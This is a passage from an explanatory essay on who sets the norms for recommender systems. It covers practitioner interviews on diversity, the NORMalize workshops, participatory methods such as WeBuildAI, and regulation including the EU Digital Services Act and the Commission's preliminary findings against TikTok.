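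The main objection to this approach is that a feed affects people other than its user. If the baker turns down every post about equality, she may never see the fruit picker's account of her housing, and she will still vote on the bill. Any harm from that choice would fall mostly on other people. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between autonomy and outcomes for society, and warn of a "values-based filter bubble" in which users amplify only what fits their ideology.

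Defenders of user control can answer that ranking by engagement doesn't account for outsiders either, and that users may give more weight to the public good than the algorithm does. The evidence on the second point is mixed. In the feeds people designed with Schwartz's values, posts about the welfare of others gained more than posts about achievement, power and wealth (4.47 against 1.27, where the largest possible gain was 42.4). But in Alexandria, 43.2% of people with the full library turned down "collectivism", the same share as turned down spam. In any case, people who want to see posts about caring don't necessarily choose feeds that have good effects on others.

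Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far each user can turn a value up or down, with the limit based on what other users see. Suppose 90% of users see at least three posts expressing tolerance in every hundred. The platform could let people turn tolerance down to three posts per hundred, but no further. Users would still decide how to trade values off against each other, but only above that minimum, which protects other people's interests and somewhat restricts the user's freedom. Because users can't each set the minimum for themselves, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose choosing it democratically.

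## How practitioners, newcomers and users take part in setting norms

At present, the people who set limits on a feed mostly work for the organisation that runs it. The democratic choice that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues would like is rare. Media staff have long made such choices. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform Educate Entertain...and Recommend* (2022), a British report on public broadcasters, editors are already recommending when they decide what goes on the front page or gets the prime-time slot. With a recommender system, they have to describe those choices precisely enough for software, and colleagues who have used the same word for years may then find they mean different things by it.

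### Choosing five items out of fifteen

For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues interviewed 12 people at three Dutch public organisations between December 2022 and March 2023. All three organisations were building or considering a recommender. Six interviewees worked for a broadcaster, four for a library and two for a news organisation. Following earlier work on news recommenders by Annelien Smets and colleagues, the researchers looked for people in different roles. Four worked in business and two in curation (selecting and arranging content). Three were product owners, who decide what a development team should build, and three were developers.

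During the interview, each person received 15 items that their organisation might offer and had to pick a diverse set of five. They saw roughly what a user would see, such as a title, a summary and a cover photo, and thought aloud as they chose. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions vague and did not say whom the list was for. They were more interested in which features people considered and what they asked about than in the final five.

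The organisations had different goals. The news organisation wants to reach as many people as possible and keep them well informed. Its app opens on a front page chosen by editors, who can switch off the recommenders at any time. A personalised system under development would show readers important news they have missed. The library wants to increase both the number of people who read and how much they read. It also wants to make up for a catalogue in which many of the authors are white American men.

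The broadcaster wants viewers to recognise themselves in its programmes and to get to know people unlike them. For a farmer who watches farming programmes, another farming programme serves the first goal and a series about city life serves the second. One interviewee said that colleagues tended to confuse giving different people different programmes with covering one topic from several perspectives.

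All but one of the interviewees tried to balance categories or topics. Almost as many talked about people, who could be the users, the creators or the subjects of an item. Some interviewees wanted to recommend popular items because people are probably looking for them, while others thought these items needed no more exposure. At the library, some were content for people to read only comics and manga, while others wanted to push them towards literature.

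Vrijenhoek and colleagues identified four tactics for making a list diverse. Two of these, fitting the list to the user and relating it to the world, can each be done in two opposite ways.

| Tactic | Example from the interviews | What the system would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Make the items differ from one another | A balance of entertainment and information | The category of each item |
| Pick items that are varied in themselves | A political programme with guests from most major parties | Who appears in each item |
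| Serve the user's particular needs | Books for people who find reading difficult | How well the user reads |
| Broaden the user's horizons | A programme slightly at odds with what the viewer believes | What the user likes or thinks |
| Mirror the world | Parties in proportion to their place in government | The current proportions |
| Counter the world | A political outsider, or a minority culture | Who counts as an outsider or a minority |

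The last two rows would often give the same list opposite scores, yet one interviewee at the broadcaster suggested both. Interviewees also sometimes wanted less variety, for example only books that fit the time a reader has. They often spoke of a list being "diverse enough", which depends on a chosen reference point, such as national population statistics. For these reasons, Vrijenhoek and colleagues think a standard definition of diversity is unlikely to be achievable, and advise each organisation to work out its own.

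The interviews support that advice better than they support the prediction. A dozen people in similar organisations meant different things when each answered a vague question alone, but the interviews don't show what they would have settled on after a month of working together on one system. Still, the broadcaster's two goals would conflict however long its staff talked.

Nine of the 12 interviewees were men and 11 were white, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues say reflects the people who work on recommenders in the Netherlands. They consider the group suitable for studying what practitioners now mean by diversity, but not for deciding what it should mean. Some answers support their caution. Several interviewees treated programmes or books on LGBTQ themes as diverse in themselves. Another such programme adds no variety for a gay viewer who watches little else, so these interviewees seem to have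 had a viewer from the majority in mind.

### Other studies of newsrooms and broadcasters

Public broadcasters are often reluctant to leave diversity to software. Sørensen (2019), in *Public Service Media, Diversity and Algorithmic Recommendation*, interviewed developers, data scientists and project leaders at nine European public media organisations. They considered diversity essential to their catalogues but preferred to have editors control it rather than an algorithm. They had no formal definition of diversity, which Sørensen attributed to politicians, practitioners and users understanding the word differently.

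Mariella Bastian, Natali Helberger and Mykola Makhortykh interviewed people from different departments of two newspapers for *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA*. The interviewees differed on how important various values were, but saw diversity as a core value for a news recommender. This fits the Dutch results, since people can agree that diversity matters without agreeing on what it is.

*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020), a study at the Dutch newspaper FD, found that the newspaper's recommender gave readers more diverse and serendipitous articles than lists editors compiled by hand. The study covers only one recommender at one newspaper, but it is a good reason to score editors' lists with the same metrics as recommenders before treating those lists as the safe option.

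Practical constraints also affect which values influence the ranking. Van Es and Nguyen (2026), in *Balancing Needs and Values*, held workshops and interviews with journalists, editors, chief editors and technical staff in the Netherlands. They found a tendency to prioritize technical features that suit immediate business goals. They attribute this to practical reasons rather than ill will or a lack of interest in other values, and add that some of those involved had misconceptions about how recommenders work.

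Public funding doesn't remove such constraints. Sørensen (2020), in *The Datafication of Public Service Media*, followed the introduction of personalisation at the Danish broadcaster DR through repeated interviews. The process was long and difficult, partly because DR was organised around producing broadcasts and partly because of what people expect from a public service. Interviews about ideals may therefore overstate how much those ideals affect the product. A manager can sincerely rank diversity first and still launch the click-based model because it is the only one ready.

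### The NORMalize workshops

The interviewees already worked on recommenders in organisations with a public mission. Many engineers have had no training in arguing about what a system ought to do, and the NORMalize workshops were set up to give them some. The workshops took place in 2023, 2024 and 2025 at RecSys, the field's main technical conference. In their plan for the first one, Vrijenhoek and colleagues distinguish the "norm-curious", who are new to the subject, from the "norm-active", who already work on it. That workshop, in Singapore in September 2023, had two interactive 80-minute sessions for the norm-curious in the morning and research presentations by the norm-active in the afternoon.

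The plan for the morning began with a lecture on the principles of normative thinking. Participants then split into groups and worked through a real system, such as YouTube or Spotify:

1. They establish when, where and how people use the system, and what it recommends.
2. They list the stakeholders and the norms and values that matter to each.
3. They look for conflicts between the values and for harmful consequences.
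4. They divide a hundred points among the values, with each member speaking for one stakeholder.
5. They describe the recommender that would result, and present it to the other groups.

The fixed total makes the exercise harder than listing values, because a group can give privacy ten more points only by taking them from something else. The roles also help, because an engineer who speaks for an unknown musician has to look for the best argument for an interest that isn't her own.

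The totals are less informative than they seem because they depend on who is in the group. Suppose three people represent listeners, musicians and the company, and the group averages their proposals. For fairness to musicians, they propose 10, 70 and 10 points, which average 30. If the group decides that signed and independent musicians need separate representatives, and both propose 70, the average rises to 40 although nobody has changed their mind. If the group bargains instead of averaging, the result may favour its most persuasive member.

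A team also can't copy the points into a ranking formula, because the weights there set how much of one score makes up for a loss in another, and they depend on how the team scales each score. Points can only express trade-offs between values. Someone who thinks a video app should never guess at its users' illnesses wants a rule against it, and can't express that by giving privacy 15 points.

The 2024 workshop, in Bari, used debate instead. *NORMalize 2024* (Starke, Vrijenhoek and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned session in which participants would practise normative reasoning and constructive disagreement by responding to provocative statements called "disagreenotes". The organisers prepared to argue both sides of each statement, so that there would be a discussion even if the whole room agreed. This also made it easier for people not to take criticism personally.

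Starke and colleagues report that the first statement participants discussed was that we do not need personalised recommender systems. Participants asked what "need" meant, since nobody needs a feed the way they need water. They wanted some news to reach everyone, but also pointed out that personalisation can show people regional stories that would never make a national homepage. They concluded that designers should first ask what need a system meets, and whether a system without personalisation would meet it better.

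The second statement was that it is nonsense to strive for unbiased AI because unbiased data doesn't exist. The audience accepted the premise but disputed the conclusion. Some asked whether it would be more practical to reduce particular biases and be open about whom the data represents. They also debated how to divide responsibility among developers, users and others.

The third statement was that governments should go no further than ethical guidelines and other non-binding policy. Participants generally favoured more regulation, provided the laws were clear, and said there was no evidence yet that regulation hinders innovation. Starke and colleagues call this position "perhaps unsurprising", since people at the main conference had complained a good deal about European law. The participants had chosen to spend an afternoon on norms, so their views are a poor guide to what the rest of the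 profession thinks. The organisers also raised a problem for supporters of regulation, that European laws impose European values on the rest of the world.

The last statement proposed not holding NORMalize the next year. RecSys had 21 workshops in 2024, several on related subjects, and the organisers wondered whether a small one should make way for others. Participants saw the point but thought NORMalize was probably the only workshop that had managed to bring several disciplines into the conference.

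The NORMalize workshop returned in September 2025 as a half-day event in Prague. Michiels and colleagues planned a breakout discussion on the difficulties of working across disciplines. It was allotted 45 minutes, much less than the morning of group work two years earlier, and the rest of the programme consisted of talks (NORMalize, 2025). In one, "Are we the Monsters?", Robin Verachtert discussed the constraints that teams face when they try to build values into working news recommenders.

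Such exercises can teach people to notice a normative choice, argue for someone else's interest and give reasons for a priority. It is much less clear whether anyone builds a different system afterwards. The 2024 report records what people said on the day, but not what they did later in their jobs. The workshops did publish research, with nine papers in 2023 and six in 2024, and some of that research continued. The 2024 papers included the list of values for the Monasterium.net archive, a project that later held focus groups. In 2025, a team working with the BBC presented tests of the commonality metric on podcast recommendations. Both projects might have gone ahead without the workshops. Better evidence would come from asking attendees and similar non-attendees to justify a ranking decision six months later, and having judges compare the answers without knowing who had attended.

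NORMalize had no 2026 edition at RecSys and is not among the 15 workshops listed in ACM RecSys' *Workshops* (2026). BEYOND, scheduled for the morning of 2 October 2026, covers some of the same subjects. Its call for papers includes value conflicts and participatory and value-sensitive design, and invites accounts from industry and the public sector.

### Asking experts, audiences and citizens

A workshop of 40 people can also produce something that others use. Stray and colleagues began their list of values for recommender systems by merging four existing collections: a survey of policy documents on AI ethics, a large BBC study of its users and, from the engineering association IEEE, a set of wellbeing metrics and a process for ethical design. They then added known problems such as polarisation, and ideas that such lists tend to miss, including the feminist ethic of care and African philosophical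 traditions that emphasise bonds between people.

The next step involved the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network of about 100 companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. About 40 people from its membership each picked a type of recommender, such as social media or news, and rated how important each value was for it. They then discussed the values in small groups, and Stray and colleagues revised the list and its definitions. Nearly all of this input came from professionals. Ordinary users contributed mainly through earlier BBC research, which had turned what they said into a list.

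*Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) ran two focus groups of six or seven people, each with at least two practitioners, two researchers in human-computer interaction and two frequent users of commerce platforms. The groups started from values found in the literature and discussed which ones were vital. The study then kept every value that either group had retained, so that neither could remove something the other cared about, but this rule makes lists longer and leaves conflicts to be resolved later. The users had also identified themselves as sensitive to values, which probably made them unlike most shoppers.

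The Dutch broadcaster goes beyond discussion by letting viewers' survey answers affect what it recommends. Every day it asks users to score programmes they have recently watched, for instance on whether certain population groups appear or whether there are several perspectives. It combines the answers into a "public value score", which its recommender balances against personal relevance. Viewers' influence is still limited, because the recommendations appear fairly low on a home page that staff mostly fill by hand, and the survey misses people who found nothing worth watching.

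A population survey could give users a say in setting norms. In *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, Meese and Herbertson (2025) propose asking a nationally representative sample of Australians to rate news items separately for personal interest and public interest. Software would extend the ratings to other articles, and news services could use them as weights when re-ranking a feed. Asking separate questions is useful because someone may find a tax bill boring but think it matters to the country. However, respondents first read a short description of the public interest, so whoever writes it has some influence over the results. Meese and Herbertson accept that opinions may change over time but still regard them as a vital baseline. Feeds built with their proposed method have not yet been tested.

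In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published WeBuildAI, a method that gives the people affected by an algorithm a vote on each decision it makes. They developed it with a charity whose volunteers collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a computer model of their views on who should get a donation. When a new donation came in, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each recipient points according to its place in each ranking.

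Suppose three models rank a nearby pantry first, a school second and a distant shelter third, while two rank the school first, the shelter second and the pantry third. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, the pantry gets 6, the school 7 and the shelter 2. The school wins, although three of the five models ranked the pantry first, because no model ranked the school last. Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident their models represented their beliefs, and that the resulting algorithm distributed donations better.

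The same method could rank a feed, since the models vote automatically, without a meeting. But a model can become outdated as its owner's views change, and with millions of voters, few people would check whether theirs still matched their views.

### Whether the people affected should decide

The main argument for all these methods is that people affected by a decision are entitled to a say in it. A music service's ranking rules affect a harpist's income, and she can't negotiate them as she would a contract. Participation can also improve the decision, because the people affected know things that developers don't. Vrijenhoek and colleagues cite research showing that people are less aware of the needs of groups they don't belong to. A more varied group might catch mistakes such as assuming that every viewer belongs to the majority.

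How strong a claim people have to help set a recommender's norms depends partly on what they stand to lose. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* contrasts music streaming, where the risks are mostly acceptable, with jobs and medicine, where a recommender can create substantial risks for some groups. Job applicants therefore have a stronger claim than people choosing a playlist.

Professionals have a claim to set norms too, since good editors sometimes give space to stories that most readers would vote down. Engineers at a large platform have a weaker claim, because nobody hired them for their editorial judgement. An elected government has the widest mandate, but a news app that took its ranking rules from the government would be badly placed to criticise it.

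Even where the people affected should have a say, they can't all take part, so any process depends on representatives. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues chose their 25 participants from more than 70 candidates, using a partly automated score to balance roles and gender. But they sought high-profile experts connected with the archive, so they balanced roles and gender only among insiders. Choosing people by lottery avoids that problem but can miss small groups. A random panel of 25 has a 47% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 3% of the population. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they must then decide which groups qualify, and two members can hardly speak for everyone in their group.

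A representative panel may still have no power. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder from manipulation to citizen control, and classed consultation with no guarantee of influence as tokenism. The Partnership on AI survey was a consultation, and was not presented as a way to govern anyone's feed. The broadcaster's score is higher on the ladder because it alters recommendations, but staff write the questions and can change how much the score counts. Participants in WeBuildAI had more power, because their models voted on each donation. An organisation can reasonably ask only for advice if it says so. If it promises more, it should announce beforehand how it will use the result, and give reasons if it departs from that result.

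Companies will object that they can't hand over decisions that might bankrupt them. The tendency van Es and Nguyen describe suggests that companies would often put business goals ahead of a panel's recommendations anyway. A company could instead publish its limit at the start, for example that a new ranking may reduce reading time by up to 2%, and accept whatever the panel chooses within it. Critics could fairly reply that the company has then made the most important decision alone, but they would have a published figure to dispute, which most users don't have now.

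In any process that counts everyone's answers equally, a majority can drown out a minority, even if the participants are perfectly representative. Suppose 1,000 people rate articles about farm workers' housing for public interest on a scale from 1 to 5. The 30 farm workers answer 5 and everyone else answers 2. The average is 2.09, compared with 2.00 without the farm workers. If the news app ranks by that average, the people who know most about the housing have almost no effect on whether anyone reads about it. A Borda count would help little if most of the other 970 ranked the subject near the bottom.

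The app could calculate each group's ratings separately and guarantee some space to subjects that any group considers vital, but that would give groups a reason to exaggerate. A guaranteed minimum for minority voices in general is simpler and harder to exploit. It would have to be set outside the survey, for example in the broadcaster's remit or the law, because otherwise a majority could vote it away the next year.

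## What the law requires and how regulators test it

A law can set minimum duties that apply even if a company or most of its users object. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets several such duties for recommender systems. It requires companies to explain their rankings, let people turn off personalisation, and look for harm, but it has few rules about what a system should rank first.

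### Four articles and the values behind them

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Main values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | State the recommender's main parameters, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them | Transparency and autonomy |
| 38 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Autonomy and privacy |
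| 34 | The same large services | Assess systemic risks every year, including the recommender's part in them | Wellbeing, safety, fundamental rights and public debate |
| 35 | The same large services | Reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | The same as Article 34 |

Article 27 requires a platform to name its most important criteria for recommending content, but not to publish their weights, such as X's 0.5 for a like. Profiling, in Article 38, means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. Neither a feed in time order nor a list of the country's most-watched videos involves profiling, so the article lets people avoid personalisation but not necessarily ranking by engagement.

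The systemic risks in Article 34 include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on elections, media pluralism, children, and physical and mental wellbeing. The article doesn't define wellbeing or specify how to weigh it against free expression, so each company has to decide both first and then defend its decisions to the regulator.

These rules cover services that distribute what their users supply. A newspaper that recommends only its own articles falls outside all four.

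### Checking the controls

Courts and researchers can test some of these duties with an ordinary phone. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a choice of feed that was easy to reach and that lasted. The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom had brought the case. It complained that the feed without profiling was hard to find on Facebook and Instagram, that the apps switched back to the profiled feed when a user reopened them or moved between sections, and that users could not make their choice permanent. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the ruling as the first time a court applied the DSA's rules on the transparency and control of recommenders.

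Anyone can check such a complaint by choosing the other feed, then closing and reopening the app. The test is reliable because two testers should see the same result. But it shows only that users can leave the profiled feed, not that the alternative is any good.

Fabbri and the computer scientist Ludovico Boratto examined a wider range of controls in a 2025 audit of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Because the wording of Article 27 of the DSA is open to interpretation, they first proposed a meaning for each of its key terms. For each type of recommender on Instagram and TikTok, they then compared the signals and controls disclosed in the audit reports that the DSA requires. They also proposed a compliance standard and designs that would let users choose between algorithms and direct what they see.

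The thesis documents uneven compliance. Facebook's page on the main parameters of its notification recommender appeared blank until an update in March 2025. Filters that block keywords are one of the most common controls on short-video platforms, but they work differently across platforms. Fabbri compares these platforms on five points, including how easy the controls are to reach, what reasons users can give for disliking a video, and whether they can withdraw earlier feedback.

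This kind of audit can reveal a missing control or an empty page, but not how much a control changes the feed. It also relies on audit reports from auditors whom the platforms pay. Fabbri and collaborators later built a short-video platform to study how people use such controls. That gets closer to measuring the controls' effects, but a regulator needs to test TikTok itself to find out whether its buttons work.

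### The case against TikTok's design

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened an investigation of TikTok in 2024. It announced its first findings on the app's design on 6 February 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*. It alleged that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender could harm users. It also alleged that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

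The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards too weak. Users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parents needed time and skill to use the parental controls. Its evidence included TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, a review of scientific research, and interviews with experts, including some in behavioural addiction. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

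TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them.

To win, the Commission has to show that TikTok assessed the risk of compulsive use badly or did too little about it. It doesn't have to settle how far such features cause compulsive use, which scientists still dispute. A company that never looked at how long children watch at night could fail on risk assessment even if the harm turned out to be small.

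### The case against TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The European Commission published findings about minors' accounts in July and preliminary findings about TikTok's ranking on 6 November. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it alleges that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole" and says it can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

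*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and also obtained internal documents and data. Officials said they had not needed the exact algorithm. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while.

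The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This is a sensible defence against Goodhart's law, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the results. TikTok can examine the evidence, which provides some check, but it is not a neutral reviewer. The number of videos alone is weak evidence of how many people get such feeds, because 20,000 videos could come from 200 accounts or from 20.

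TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*). By mid-November the company still had to respond formally. All the findings remain preliminary. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

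The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. That would help someone who lingered on sad videos without wanting more of them, but it would do less for a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos.

### Measuring the wrong thing

TikTok had identified part of this risk in its 2025 risk report, where it accepted that repeated viewing of permitted videos may harm wellbeing (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The company rates rabbit holes only as part of a category that also includes dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. It rates that category "medium-high" before safeguards and "medium" after them.

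The main safeguard is "dispersion", software that avoids showing a run of similar videos on sensitive themes. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cites how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos TikTok allows, so removals can't show whether it works. The report also measures user tools by how many people adopt them rather than by what the tools do. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, these measures lack content validity because they miss what they are supposed to measure.

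Even a direct measure of dispersion can mislead. Suppose 20 of the next 100 videos in a feed are about sadness. If the system spaces them out to one in every five videos instead of showing all 20 in a row, the longest run falls from 20 to 1, but the user still sees 20. If the harm comes from the total, spacing them out does not reduce it. A regulator would therefore need to count both the longest run and the total, and compare similar accounts with dispersion on and off.

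TikTok has run a comparison of that kind. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported and Martin describes, the company excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death shows the ethical problem with such tests, though it doesn't show whether the changes would have helped him. A short trial is easier to defend when nobody knows whether a safeguard works, and a company could keep children out of the group that doesn't get it.

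### Off switches in Europe and Australia

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but the act is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The act would replace a directive on unfair commercial practices and would cover every business that sells to consumers, including the newspapers and streaming services that the DSA leaves out.

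The Digital Fairness Act would require services to let users disable features designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The words "reasonably foreseen" extend this requirement to features that nobody built for that purpose. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this act and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

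The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Consumer law could then protect people who spend time but no money on an app.

The main dispute is whether such features should be off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign network European Digital Rights, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered this but rejected it, partly to avoid disrupting businesses and consumers' experience. She argues that an off switch leaves the work to users and could become as tiresome as cookie banners. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred features that people opt into. That figure excludes everyone who opposed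 action, so it is weak evidence of public opinion. Her point about effort is a good one, though, because many people never open their settings.

The KIDS Act would go further and change how platforms rank content for children. Martin reports that it would prohibit recommendations to them based solely on engagement signals. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the DSA already requires platforms to protect minors, and that guidelines from July 2025 suggest adapting recommenders to do so. The KIDS Act would turn part of that advice into a specific ban.

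The Prime Minister of Australia announced draft legislation on 8 September in *My Feed, My Way* (2026), requiring platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Parliament approved the framework on 25 November, with a 12-month transition, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). Users could choose to see posts from accounts they follow first every time they sign in, which deals with the problem Bits of Freedom found at Meta. Fines can reach about A$109 million.

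A notification should reach many people who would never look for a setting. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would still have preferred personalised content to be off until users asked for it. Few people may use the choice. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. If the others have considered the question, low use doesn't mean the law has failed, because it protects people's choice whatever they decide. But low use does mean that the law can't be the main protection against harm from the personalised feed.

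### China's rules on what to promote

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. Like the DSA, they require services to explain the basic principles of their recommendations and to offer an option that doesn't depend on personal characteristics. They also let users switch recommendations off and delete the labels a service has given them, and they prohibit algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The EU adopted some of these protections later and is still debating others.

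But the rules also require services to uphold "mainstream" values, spread "positive energy", and prominently display content that fits those values on home pages and trending lists. A fruit picker's angry account of her housing might be legal but have little chance of appearing on such a home page. The state therefore shapes what users see as well as protecting their choices. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms with the authorities.

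The DSA doesn't specify which views platforms should promote. A sceptic could still worry that a duty to protect "civic discourse" will lead platforms to demote lawful but uncomfortable speech, since a company may make its feed blander to avoid a fine. Officials in the TikTok case stressed that they were not asking for content to be removed, but demoting a post can reduce its audience almost as much as removing it.

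### Minimum duties and particular systems

The NORMalize organisers, such as Starke and colleagues, see normative thinking as leading to conclusions about particular systems. Legislators, however, write duties that apply to thousands of services, many of which they have never seen.

The case for judging each system separately is that the same feature can have different effects on different services. Autoplay can keep someone watching videos past midnight, but on a music service it is how an album plays from one track to the next. A ban would help that viewer but inconvenience people listening to albums. General rules about content would work even less well, because a library, a newspaper and a dance-music app have good reasons to want different kinds of diversity. A numerical target in law would also give every publisher a reason to game it.

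The case for general duties is that a company can reason carefully about its own system and still choose the norm that suits its shareholders. Competition makes the problem worse, because a platform that gives up viewing time for its users' sake may lose them to a rival that doesn't. If a rule binds both, neither can use that risk as an excuse. Dittmer, drawing on Amnesty International's experience researching TikTok, argues that the DSA's reliance on companies' own risk reports slows enforcement and leaves regulators to prove non-compliance without clear standards. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

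The two positions mostly don't conflict. A legal minimum prohibits certain practices for every service, while normative thinking helps a designer choose among the many rankings that remain lawful. Starke and colleagues themselves write that legislation can guard against harmful norms and set standards, while designers decide which values to build in. Articles 34 and 35 even require something close to normative thinking, because each large platform must examine its own risks and justify its remedies, and a regulator can reject its answer.

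A service that reasons carefully about its own system can still conclude that it should break the legal minimum. A video service might decide that a woman recovering from an eating disorder is safer with a profiled feed that filters out dieting videos than with a list of the most-watched ones. If the service is large enough, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act still requires it to offer her the list. Ranking extreme dieting videos lower for everyone would remove most of the danger. If no such remedy existed, there would be a case for an exception, but the service should have to argue for it in public, because a company that merely wanted users' data would also claim that profiling makes them safer.

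The harder disagreement is over how specific the minimum should be. Detailed rules work well for duties that an inspector can check in a minute, such as whether an app keeps the user's chosen feed after being closed. A broad duty works better than detailed rules for the effects of a ranking, which vary between services and change with every update, but only if the company has to measure the harm it claims to have reduced.
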